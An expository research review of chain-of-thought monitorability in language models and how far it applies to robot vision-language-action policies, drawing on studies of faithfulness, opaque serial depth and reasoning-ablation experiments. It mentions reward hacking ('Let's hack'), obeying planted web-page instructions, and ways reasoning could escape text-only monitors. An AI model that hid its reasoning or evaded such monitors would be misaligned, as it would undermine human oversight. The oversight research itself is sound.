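# Chain-of-thought monitorability in language models as a guide to overseeing robot reasoning

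## What written reasoning is in language models and in robot policies

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. A model fixing a bug, for example, may write several pages about where the fault could lie, trying and abandoning an idea before it produces the corrected code. Because people and other programs can read this text, AI safety researchers have proposed having a second system read it and raise an alarm at signs of an intent to cause harm. They use "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can detect a given property of a system's behaviour from what the overseer can observe, which here is chiefly the reasoning text.

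Some robots now produce text too. Their control software is built from a language model that can also process images, and it may write out a plan or just name the next step before the arm moves. Whether this text offers the same opportunity for oversight as a language model's chain of thought depends on how each system produces its text and what it then does with it.

### Language models and their monitors

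A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network runs all the text so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for each candidate. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model generates both its reasoning and its answer this way. The reasoning comes first, so it is available as input for later reasoning and for the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this text as working memory and argue that today's models have to use it for hard enough tasks.

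The first chains of thought came from prompting. Users asked an ordinary model to think step by step, and its answers improved. For reasoning models, developers add reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a problem many times, score the final answers, and adjust the network to make the token sequences that led to good scores more likely. In the simplest version, nobody scores the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues compare this ungraded reasoning to activations, the network's internal numbers, which training also shapes only through the result. Training pushes a model's visible answers to look helpful and harmless. Ungraded reasoning is mostly free of that pressure, so it may contain things the answer would leave out, such as an intent to misbehave.

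A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads this text, together with other relevant information, and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful. So far it has usually been a second, less capable language model prompted with what to look for. After a flag, the surrounding software can block the response, substitute a safer action, or send the case for closer review. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Others followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page, and one of them wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of actions would show the transfer but not the reason for it.

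The paper by Korbak and colleagues appeared in July 2025 and was revised in December. Its authors come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may be monitorable: on some tasks the model cannot succeed without writing its reasoning down (necessity), and on others it may tend to do so anyway (propensity). They regard the opportunity to monitor as fragile, because heavier reinforcement learning, direct grading of the reasoning, or new architectures that compute in unreadable vectors could each erode it. They ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training.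 Korbak and colleagues present monitoring as one safety layer among several, warn that benign-looking reasoning proves little when a model could do the task without writing it down, and accept that a developer might reasonably trade a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment.

### How a robot policy turns images into movement

In robotics, a policy is the function that maps a robot's observations to its movements. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a language instruction to motor commands. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe one in enough detail to follow it through a full cycle. Their company, Physical Intelligence, built it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

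Each cycle starts with an observation consisting of images from up to four cameras, the joint angles, the pose of the grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheeled base. The policy also receives an instruction such as "put away the dishes". Encoders turn image patches and words into vectors and arrange them in a single sequence, which goes into the backbone. The backbone is a large Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) whose initial weights come from a vision-language model trained on web data. It then generates a few words naming the next subtask, for instance "pick up the plate". In π0.5, this subtask is the reasoning text. More generally, reasoning text means any words a VLA policy generates before or while acting, such as a scene description, a plan or a causal explanation. Many policies generate none.

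The action expert, a smaller set of network weights, then turns the backbone's internal state into continuous movement. Using a method called flow matching, it starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps towards movements like those in the robot demonstrations it learned from. Each call of the policy produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out at 50 commands per second. Simple controllers drive the joints to the target positions without a separate trajectory planner or collision check, so nothing in this robot checks a movement after the policy outputs it. The execution window is the time the robot spends on the committed part of a chunk. When it ends, the next call is due, with new images. π0.5 generates the subtask text less often than it computes movements.

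Black and colleagues write the arrangement as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask text and $a_{t:t+H}$ the action chunk. The rightmost factor covers writing the subtask, and the one before it covers choosing the movements. The movement factor doesn't include the original instruction $\ell$, so movement depends only on the observation and the subtask. If the backbone wrote "pick up the cup" when someone had asked for the plate, the arm's movements would be based only on that text and the images. The designers chose to leave $\ell$ out, but other designers have included it.

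### What the reasoning text looks like

Embodied chain of thought (ECoT) is the oldest and most elaborate of the well-known formats. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) named it in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they trained a policy to write reasoning text before each action. The text has fixed fields in a fixed order. The policy restates the instruction, lists the steps of a plan, picks the current step, and gives a direction of motion such as "move left". It then gives the pixel position of the gripper, followed by the name and bounding box of each object in view. The researchers wanted the text to tie the plan to the camera image, because a sensible plan can still refer to the wrong bowl. Their policy has no action expert, so after the reasoning it emits seven more tokens, one for each dimension of the movement, each standing for one of 256 possible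 values.

By comparison, the single line of text in π0.5 gives little detail. "Pick up the plate" contains no coordinates and no reason for choosing the plate over the cup, although Black and colleagues also trained the model to predict the bounding boxes of relevant objects before the subtask.

The policy in *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes a short passage before every action chunk, which in the main simulated benchmark is ten time steps of seven numbers each. In one run, the robot dropped the butter it was carrying. The next passage restated that "the butter needs to be moved into the basket", and the arm went back for it. Most passages are about that plain. Automatic checks of 1,000 passages found that nearly all mentioned an object and a spatial relation, but only 38% contained a phrase linking the goal or the scene to the next step. Yin, Lin and colleagues leave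 branching plans, such as those that prepare for a failed grasp, to future work.

Their formula for the policy resembles the one for π0.5, but it keeps the instruction in the movement term, $P(A \mid V, L, R)$, where $A$ stands for the actions, $V$ for the images, $L$ for the instruction and $R$ for the reasoning. The network can therefore work directly from the instruction and, at least in principle, disregard the reasoning it has just written.

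*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a driving model that generates text giving a cause for each decision. At an all-way stop, the model generated text saying that the car was "decelerating and stopping at the intersection due to the stop sign and oncoming traffic" and had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck. The explanations take this causal form because of the training data, for which annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a closed list, then cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. At run time, an action expert takes in the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation, and outputs roughly six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature.

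### Useful, faithful and monitorable text

Abstracts of papers on robot reasoning often claim both better performance and better interpretability. One can improve without the other, and an overseer needs something more specific than either.

Performance is the easiest to measure. Zawalski and colleagues report that ECoT raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an existing policy, by 28 percentage points on a set of difficult generalisation tasks. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) describes recipes in which developers use reasoning text during training to shape the network's internal representations, then run the robot without generating any. The training text may have improved the robot's performance, but a monitor would have no reasoning to read while the robot runs.

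Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reflects the process that actually produced the action. It is hard to establish, because a sentence can match a movement without having helped produce it. A mismatch is much easier to spot, and *Alpamayo-R1* provides a clear example. When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded the model only for explanations that a large reasoning model graded highly, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for agreement between explanation and planned trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The explanations had become better descriptions of how to drive in that situation but less accurate about what the car was about to do. Adding a separate reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85, but this doesn't establish whether the explanation caused the trajectory or merely matched it.

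Monitorability depends on whether the text contains what an overseer needs to detect a particular kind of harm. If a kitchen robot writes "pick up the knife" and then picks up the knife, the text may be perfectly faithful, but an overseer still can't learn from it where the knife will go next or who is standing beside the counter. Conversely, Korbak and colleagues point out that a CoT can be worth reading even when it is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, since the words "Let's sabotage" are enough to raise an alarm even if most of the computation behind them was not written down.

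### Where the words come from

A language model learns to write from human text, and reinforcement learning on outcomes then changes its reasoning with little pressure to keep it readable. Robot datasets, by contrast, record images, instructions and movements but seldom reasoning, so developers usually add it afterwards. Black and colleagues labelled subtasks by hand. Zawalski and colleagues built a pipeline of other models, in which a program derived labels such as "move left" from the arm's recorded movement over the next four time steps, and Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan to fit both the instruction and those movements. For the driving model, NVIDIA combined human annotators with automatic labelling by models such as GPT-5, and the labelling model was given the two seconds before each decision and the six seconds after it.

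The policy then learns these words much as it learns the movements, by imitation. In *Alpamayo-R1* the loss for this stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\text{Reason}, a \mid o)\right]$$

The training loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the annotator's explanation and the driver's trajectory together. The explanation is a caption, written afterward by someone other than the driver or the person who steered the robot arm. A policy can therefore learn to produce good captions and good movements without one depending on the other.

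The captions also reflect what the annotators left out. Yin and colleagues instructed their annotating model to infer the effect of the previous step without stating outright whether it had succeeded or failed. NVIDIA's human annotators discarded clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. Such data give a policy few if any examples of text that announces a harmful act, so there is little reason to expect it to write statements as open as the "Let's hack" that has made language-model monitors useful.

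The contrast is one of degree, and it is weaker in newer systems. Yin and colleagues follow imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward for each attempt is a weighted sum of two scores, each either 0 or 1. One is for completing the task, and the other, which has little weight, is for formatting the text correctly. Neither score depends on what the text means. *VLA-Thinker* (2026), whose policy can also call up more visual evidence while it reasons, likewise starts with imitation of synthetic reasoning and then uses reinforcement learning on task success. This is close to how language models are trained. But Yin and colleagues also penalise the policy for drifting away from its imitation-trained version, which probably keeps the wording near the annotators' own. On their physical robot they used imitation alone, because trial and error with real hardware was unsafe. NVIDIA's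 researchers instead rewarded the explanations directly, which Korbak and colleagues list as a possible threat to monitorability.

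## Why language models must write down long reasoning, and how robot policies differ

A robot policy can learn to write good captions without relying on them when it moves. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model has to rely on what it writes when a problem is long enough, because of how information can travel through a Transformer.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A Transformer runs every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the network can perform before it outputs a token.

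The network can also use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but information still only moves upwards. For example, layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 can't use it. A result from the top of the stack gets back to the bottom only if the sampling program turns it into a token and the network reads that token as input. So any chain of dependent steps longer than the stack has to pass through generated text.

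Suppose a puzzle starts with a ball under one of five cups and then lists several hundred swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap does only a little work per token. If it must answer at once, it has to process all the swaps in one pass through its layers, and a long enough list will require more layers than it has.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this. Without a chain of thought, a Transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a narrow class that circuits of constant depth can handle. If it can first write T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Fan and Xiao (2026) trained small Transformers on the mathematical family that includes the cup puzzle. Models that had learned to write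 out the steps solved inputs of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Models that had learned to answer directly got worse as the inputs grew. Fan and Xiao also prove that filler words can't replace the chain on such tasks, however the model was trained. These results describe what happens as problems get larger, but they don't establish the size at which a particular commercial model will fail.

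Whether people can read the text is a separate question, and the answer depends on training rather than architecture. The network learned to write by predicting human text, and Korbak and colleagues observe that models still use words in their reasoning much as people do, although nothing in the network's design stops it from giving "plate" a private meaning. Korbak and colleagues call the need to write and this default readability together the externalized reasoning property.

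### Needing to write and tending to write

Language models need to write down their reasoning only on tasks too long for a single pass. On shorter tasks, a monitor has to rely on their propensity to write it down anyway. Nobody knows how much of the success of existing monitors comes from necessity and how much from propensity. A model that wrote "Let's hack" may not have needed those words to carry out the hack. Propensity is also easier to lose. A developer who penalises long chains of thought to save money may get a model that skips steps it used to write.

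Necessity is the more reliable of the two, but it only ensures that some of the reasoning behind a hard task is in the text, which may not include the part an overseer cares about. A model could write out a long calculation while a harmful aim, which takes little computation to hold, stays in its activations.

Some harms may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require extensive reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they leave the question open, and they expect the exceptions to matter more as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. There seem to be many exceptions in robotics. A robot can drop a hot pan on someone's foot or close its gripper on a hand with one ordinary movement, without any planning.

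### Testing the argument with clues

If language models must write down long reasoning, they should find it hard to do a task that requires a chain of thought while keeping the relevant reasoning out of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test of this by Emmons and colleagues (2025). They chose settings where models could perform well only with a chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to do so without a monitor detecting the target behaviour.

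A related experiment separates easy reasoning from hard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three language models maths questions with whole-number answers. They kept only questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue, and using it stood in for the harmful reasoning an overseer would want to notice.

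The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some nearly stated the answer. In one of the harder ones, the model had to solve a brainteaser in an email exchange and add four to the result. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct reading of a clue when it had to respond without a chain of thought. If that probability was 1% or less, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

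A model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue in only three of the 21,272 runs with clues in that class. But when the researchers checked only whether the model admitted to using a clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues, because a model could work through the brainteaser in full without saying where it came from.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then judged whether the first model had used a clue. It saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well, at 99%, on clues that the models could decode without writing anything. Necessity can't explain that result, but propensity may explain part of it. Another part may be that a correct answer to a very hard question looks suspicious without valid working. A monitor for a robot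 would seldom have that second advantage, because people don't expect to see working for an action like picking up a knife.

The set-up was rather artificial. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the three models, ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote a special prompt to make the models use them. They also dropped clues that a model couldn't reliably solve even with a chain of thought. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer clues.

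### Measuring computation that leaves no text

To turn the argument into something measurable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of dependent computation a system can perform without passing through something readable. Counting layers would be the obvious way to measure it, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more than others. They therefore treat the network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and define its depth as

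$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

$f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function, and $P$ is a path through that circuit from input to output. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which would be shallow but impractical. The opaque version measures the longest stretch between readable points in the circuit.

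Adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps by this count, because a circuit can add pairs of them at the same time. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons takes 9 steps. At their maximum text length, Google's Gemma 3 language models range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, since nobody can search every equivalent circuit for the shallowest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's figure and 20 to the largest's. The figure would grow much faster if a model fed its final vectors back into itself instead of words, because each hidden pass would add another full stack of layers.

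Opaque serial depth depends on which points in the computation count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. One could test whether people can use the content at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or ask whether the model was trained to make that content imitate human writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second idea into a rule. Text counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by pretraining on material people can understand, if virtually all its tokens got their meaning from that pretraining or have some other plain meaning, and if nobody has since altered the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

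Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't disqualify the text under this rule, even when they make it illegible. Sheffield and colleagues point out the advantage that a company can therefore work out the figure before it trains anything. But a low figure doesn't prove that anyone can follow the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish the figure as a proxy for how much hidden reasoning an architecture may allow. Companies have begun to discuss their models in these terms. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to concerns about the architecture of the company's Astra model by saying that the depth of its computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

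π0.5 appears to meet the readability rule comfortably, because its backbone was trained on web data and people wrote its subtask labels. The language-model argument is harder to apply to the robot because it has a long path from camera input to motor commands that doesn't pass through text.

### The longest wordless path in π0.5

Published values for π0.5 allow a rough count. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the action expert has 18 layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the expert as joined to the backbone block by block, which implies that the backbone also has 18 layers. *MambaAct* (2026) gives ten denoising steps as a common choice for policies of this type. The backbone processes the images and words once per call, and the expert runs once per denoising step.

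The longest path starts at a camera image. During the first denoising step, information can climb some way up the backbone, cross into the expert and climb the rest of the way there. Crossing over doesn't lengthen the path, so this step contributes 18 layers, not 36. It produces a slightly less noisy version of the movement, which goes in at the bottom of the expert for the second step and climbs another 18 layers. After ten rounds the movement is ready. With $L$ layers and $K$ steps, that makes

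$$L \times K = 18 \times 10 = 180 \text{ layers}$$

The total is this report's own calculation from the published values. It leaves out the image encoder, which adds some layers at the start of each call. The backbone passes through 18 layers to write one word, so producing a movement without words takes ten times as many. In a design where the expert waits for the backbone to finish, the formula becomes $L_{\text{backbone}} + K \times L_{\text{expert}}$. The later model π0.6 has a deeper network but takes fewer steps. OpenTau, a third party's rebuild of it, uses 34 layers and five steps, for a total of 170.

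Writing a subtask doesn't shorten this path. The user's instruction reaches the arm only through the subtask text, so the text is a bottleneck for the instruction. But the camera images reach the arm directly, so the policy can write "pick up the plate" without writing down anything it works out from the images about how to grip the plate, how fast to move and what to brush past on the way.

Still, 180 layers of movement generation probably allow much less reasoning than 180 layers of unrestricted computation. Each denoising step passes only a half-finished movement to the next, which is 50 actions of seven numbers each in the version that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* examines. Training is also unlikely to teach the expert to hide other information in those numbers, because it learns each step separately, from noisy versions of real movements, and never has to pass information to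 a later step.

One could also argue that the half-finished movements are readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) considers the same choice for a language model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 steps. If the vectors passed between steps count as unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it derives from. But the researchers could reduce those vectors to a few likely words at each position without hurting performance, and most of the words with appreciable probability were guesses at the final text. If the vectors count as readable, the ratio drops to 1.1.

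For π0.5, the same decision would cut the path from 180 layers to 18. An engineer could plot a half-finished movement and see roughly where the hand was going, but not why. Such movements also don't meet the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, because the expert learned them from robot demonstrations and not from human media. It seems safer for an overseer to assume 180 layers, but that figure does not measure how much the robot is planning.

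### When the scene holds the intermediate results

Robots rarely have to plan a whole task in one call, where a depth of 180 layers would be a tight limit. To pick up a plate, a policy has to find it, choose a grip and produce a smooth reach, and a network can do much of this work in parallel. Physical Intelligence's earlier policy π0 works without generating any text. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that π0's design disconnects the parts of the network that generate text, so the researchers had to copy its backbone into an ordinary vision-language model to make it produce any. Later policies do write text, but only a comparison with the text removed can establish whether they need it.

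Longer tasks have many dependent steps, but a robot can spread them over many calls because the physical world records its progress between calls. A robot stacking ten blocks doesn't need a note after the third to say that three are in place, because the next camera image shows them. On each call it only has to work out how to add one more block. The half-built stack carries the result of one pass to the start of the next, as written text does for a language model in the cup puzzle. If a policy like π0.5 makes one call a second, it can run 10,800 layers of computation in a minute, with new camera images after every 180.

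This is an extrapolation from the circuit argument, not an experimental finding, although roboticists often make a closely related assumption. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) treats the current observation as a Markov state, meaning that the observation contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. It adds in a footnote that this is "not true in general". Where it is true, a policy does not need memory, written or otherwise.

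People can look at camera images too, so the robot's opaque serial depth doesn't formally grow as the stack does. But an image of three blocks doesn't show what the stack is for or what the robot will do after finishing it, which a sentence could explain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their measure. A readable point gives a snapshot of part of a computation, and a chain of thought is unusually helpful because it often sets out the reasoning as well.

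Robots can carry information between calls in other ways. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses several. The component that picks the next subtask can take in the history of past subtasks, which is text. A separate model generates pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later, and an encoder compresses past camera frames into a fixed number of vectors. Those vectors are unreadable, but they summarise what the cameras saw, not what the policy concluded. Vector memory that a model could read, process further and write back would be more worrying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no limit on hidden reasoning based on network size or text length would then apply, because the reasoning could build up from one call to the next indefinitely.

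### Robot tasks that should still force reasoning into text

If a robot policy's only memory is its text, its movements depend on the current observation, the instruction and what it has written. When two situations produce the same observation and come with the same instruction but require different movements, the policy can tell them apart only if its text differs.

Such situations are common in kitchens. A robot that has to add exactly five scoops of flour to a large bin will see much the same thing after the third scoop as after the fourth, so it needs a written count. If it searches a row of identical drawers and closes each one after looking inside, it needs a list of those it has tried. If someone asks it to clean a shelf and put everything back where it was, it has to record the arrangement before it moves anything.

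Text should also be necessary when a single movement depends on a long calculation that the robot can't do with its hands. Imagine that the swaps in the cup puzzle are printed on a card and the robot may lift only one cup. It has to follow the whole list first, and if the list is long enough, it has to write to do so. If it could swap the cups itself, with a mark on the one that hides the ball and a tick beside each finished line, it could see its progress from the cups and the card instead of having to remember it. Assembly with glue is a more practical case, because a misplaced part may permanently block a later one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve planning problems of this general kind. A robot that can undo its mistakes can try things out instead.

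Even when a robot policy needs to write text, it may need very little. A note such as "Three scoops done" is enough to keep count, but an overseer can't learn from it what the flour is for. A policy that learns by trial and error might also find a way to keep count without text, for instance by pushing a spoon a little further along the counter after each scoop. The count would then be visible to the cameras, but a monitor that read only the text would miss it.

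## Whether robot policies need their reasoning text in order to act well

The obvious test of whether a robot policy needs its reasoning text is to remove the text and see if the robot performs worse. Roboticists have run several versions of this experiment, and the results look contradictory at first. This is partly because reasoning text can help a policy in three ways, and removing it while the robot is running doesn't undo all of them.

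### Three uses for the same words

In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) set out the three uses of reasoning text. First, it is a training target for the backbone, which learns to predict the annotators' words. A network that has learned to predict "the stove is off" probably has internal vectors that represent whether the stove is off, and the action expert can use those vectors even if the backbone never generates the sentence. Second, the text can serve as memory on long tasks if the software saves each subtask the policy generates and includes the list in later calls. Third, the action expert can use the text the backbone has just generated to compute the current movement.

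The argument that language models must write down long reasoning applies only when the system takes that text as input, either to choose the current action or on a later call. If a robot's text helps only as a training target, the developer can stop generating it after training and the robot will move just as well.

### Hiding the text from the action expert

Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA and several American universities published their experiment in October 2026. For each of four benchmarks, they trained three policies with the same architecture, close to that of π0.5. The No Reasoning policy gets no reasoning text in training. Explicit Reasoning learns to write the text, and its action expert reads it before every movement. TacitVLA learns to write the same text, but its action expert can't read what the backbone writes on the current call.

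The difference between the last two is a single setting in the attention mask, which specifies the positions in a sequence that each other position may read. A training example consists of the context, then the reasoning text, then the actions. In Explicit Reasoning the action positions can read the context and the text. In TacitVLA the mask blocks the text:

$$\text{Explicit Reasoning: } \pi(a_t \mid c_t, r_t) \qquad\qquad \text{TacitVLA: } \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

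Here $a_t$ is the action chunk on call $t$, $r_t$ is the reasoning text, and $c_t$ is the context (the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and any history the policy keeps). Both policies minimise a loss that is the sum of two terms. The first term trains the movements. The second, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, trains the backbone to predict the reasoning text and then the same action chunk as tokens. For No Reasoning, the second term covers only the action tokens.

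When the text serves only the current action, TacitVLA's advantage over No Reasoning measures how much it helps to train the model to generate the text, and Explicit Reasoning's advantage over TacitVLA measures how much it helps to read it. Lu and colleagues point out that Explicit Reasoning generates its text from the same context its action expert already has. Reading the text therefore gives the action expert more computation but no new information. A language model gains extra computation from a chain of thought when a problem is too long for a single pass, so comparing Explicit Reasoning with TacitVLA is a fairly direct test of whether these robot tasks are also too long for a single pass.

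| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard tasks (success, %) | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus (success, %) | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Closed-loop driving (scene score, %) | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| RoboMME, four counting tasks (success, %) | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| RMBench, mean of four tasks (success, %) | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks that most current policies have nearly mastered. LIBERO-Plus repeats them with changes to the camera position, lighting, object layout and other conditions, giving 10,030 cases that the policies had not trained on. The driving tests used a simulator with 441 scenes. In all of these tests, the reasoning text has no use after the current action, so TacitVLA doesn't generate any when it runs, and it reacts as quickly as No Reasoning.

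Learning to write the reasoning text improved performance on LIBERO-Plus by 5.3 percentage points, and reading it added another 0.6. In driving, learning to write the text improved performance by 6.1 points, with no further gain from reading it. Fan and Xiao's small Transformers fell to chance when the researchers erased their written steps, but losing the text barely changed these robot policies' performance on average. A developer can also easily remove the dependence, just by changing the mask before training.

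### Where reading the text did seem to help

The averages hide some large differences between conditions. When LIBERO-Plus moved the camera, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time, against 42.2% for TacitVLA and 41.0% for No Reasoning, so nearly all the benefit in that condition came from reading the text. When the benchmark disturbed the sensor input instead, TacitVLA reached 60.0%, while Explicit Reasoning reached 51.1%, no better than No Reasoning (51.7%). The LIBERO text describes where things are, which might help a policy orient itself from an unfamiliar angle but mislead it when the description comes from a corrupted image. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

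There is a smaller gap of this kind in driving. Explicit Reasoning caused collisions in 5.5% of runs, compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning, and it drove 1.01 km per infraction, compared with 0.87 km for the other two. These differences are not much bigger than the variation between repeated runs, but they concern safety, where an overseer would least want to rely on an overall score.

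Lu and colleagues also appear to have trained each policy once per setting and evaluated it with three random seeds. Their error margins, mostly about a point on LIBERO-Plus, therefore don't include differences between training runs, which can be considerable. On the RoboMME counting tasks, they retrained all three policies with three values of $\lambda$, and Explicit Reasoning ranged from 73.0% to 86.7%. TacitVLA beat No Reasoning at every value, so the benefit of using the text as a training target looks fairly solid. It is less clear whether the camera result would hold in a second training run.

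Physical robots provide better evidence that reading the text can help. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) tested why embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) reasoning works, in experiments known as ECoT-Lite. Its most successful recipe on simulated tasks was reasoning dropout, which removes the reasoning text from some training examples so that the policy learns to act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing any reasoning, close to the 90.8% achieved by a policy that wrote out the full ECoT text. Having the dropout policy write its reasoning made little difference.

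The researchers then tried the recipes on a real arm, with tasks like those in BridgeData V2, a large and varied dataset of robot demonstrations. The reasoning-dropout policy did better when it generated its reasoning text. Without the text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into obstacles. Writing down an object's bounding box or the reason for a movement could plausibly prevent such mistakes. The researchers suspect that LIBERO-90's 90 tasks are so repetitive that a policy can absorb the reasoning completely, which is harder when the training data cover thousands of tasks. If they are right, simulated benchmarks will tend to underestimate the value of text at run time. Most of the evidence in *TacitVLA* comes from such benchmarks, and the rest compares predicted trajectories with recorded drives.

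### What the earlier comparisons mixed together

Lu and colleagues argue that the earlier studies each changed something else along with the text. Reasoning dropout alters the mix of training examples, so the policy that can act without text has also been trained differently. Black and colleagues ran π0.5 without generating subtasks, but the network had learned to act on subtasks. If such a robot performs worse, the reason may only be that the network is receiving a kind of input it rarely received in training, not that the task requires the text. TacitVLA avoids this problem because its action expert never learned to read the current text. Its training data, sequences, prompts and optimiser are also the same as those for Explicit Reasoning.

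The same objection applies to *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which has some of the strongest results for policies that act without writing out their reasoning. Its policy, ERVLA, has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and learns from reasoning text with dropout, but writes none when it acts. It succeeded on 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning text. On physical robots, ERVLA also beat an ECoT policy that writes reasoning before each action. But ERVLA produces continuous movements and the ECoT policy produces action tokens one after another, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

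The researchers also measured which kinds of text help a policy that does write before it acts. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark with harder instructions, the policy succeeded 19.0% of the time with no reasoning text. Adding all the kinds of text together raised this by 8.2 points. The policy had also trained on the text, though, so the gain may come from that training or from generating the text at run time.

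Most of the useful text was about movement. Used alone, descriptions of the next movement raised success by 4.1 points, and the path of the gripper across the image raised it by 4.8. Text about the goal, the plan, the subtask or the reasons for an action, each used alone, lowered success by between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Someone checking a robot for harmful intent would mostly want to read about goals and reasons, but a developer who kept only the text that improved performance on this benchmark might well drop them. Reasons did seem to help a little when combined with movement descriptions, since the pair raised success by 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for movement descriptions alone.

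Pretraining on additional reasoning text from four robot datasets lowered this kind of policy's success on familiar VLABench tasks by 3.6 points. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes the drop to mistakes in the automatically generated annotations. The policy learns to write text with similar mistakes, and because the action tokens that follow depend on that text, it can harm the policy's performance as well as improve it.

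### Tasks that need little deliberation

These experiments don't show that robots could do without text on tasks that need long reasoning, because hardly any of the tasks need it. A typical LIBERO annotation begins "This is the initial frame. The stove (right-front) is off." It then gives the positions of a moka pot and a pan, and ends with the conclusion that the robot should turn on the stove. A network can plausibly work this out in one pass. The driving explanations are usually one sentence, and on the robot benchmarks Lu and colleagues allowed at most 256 tokens of text per call. Their policies have 2.5 to 3.9 billion parameters in total, and larger ones might make better use of longer text.

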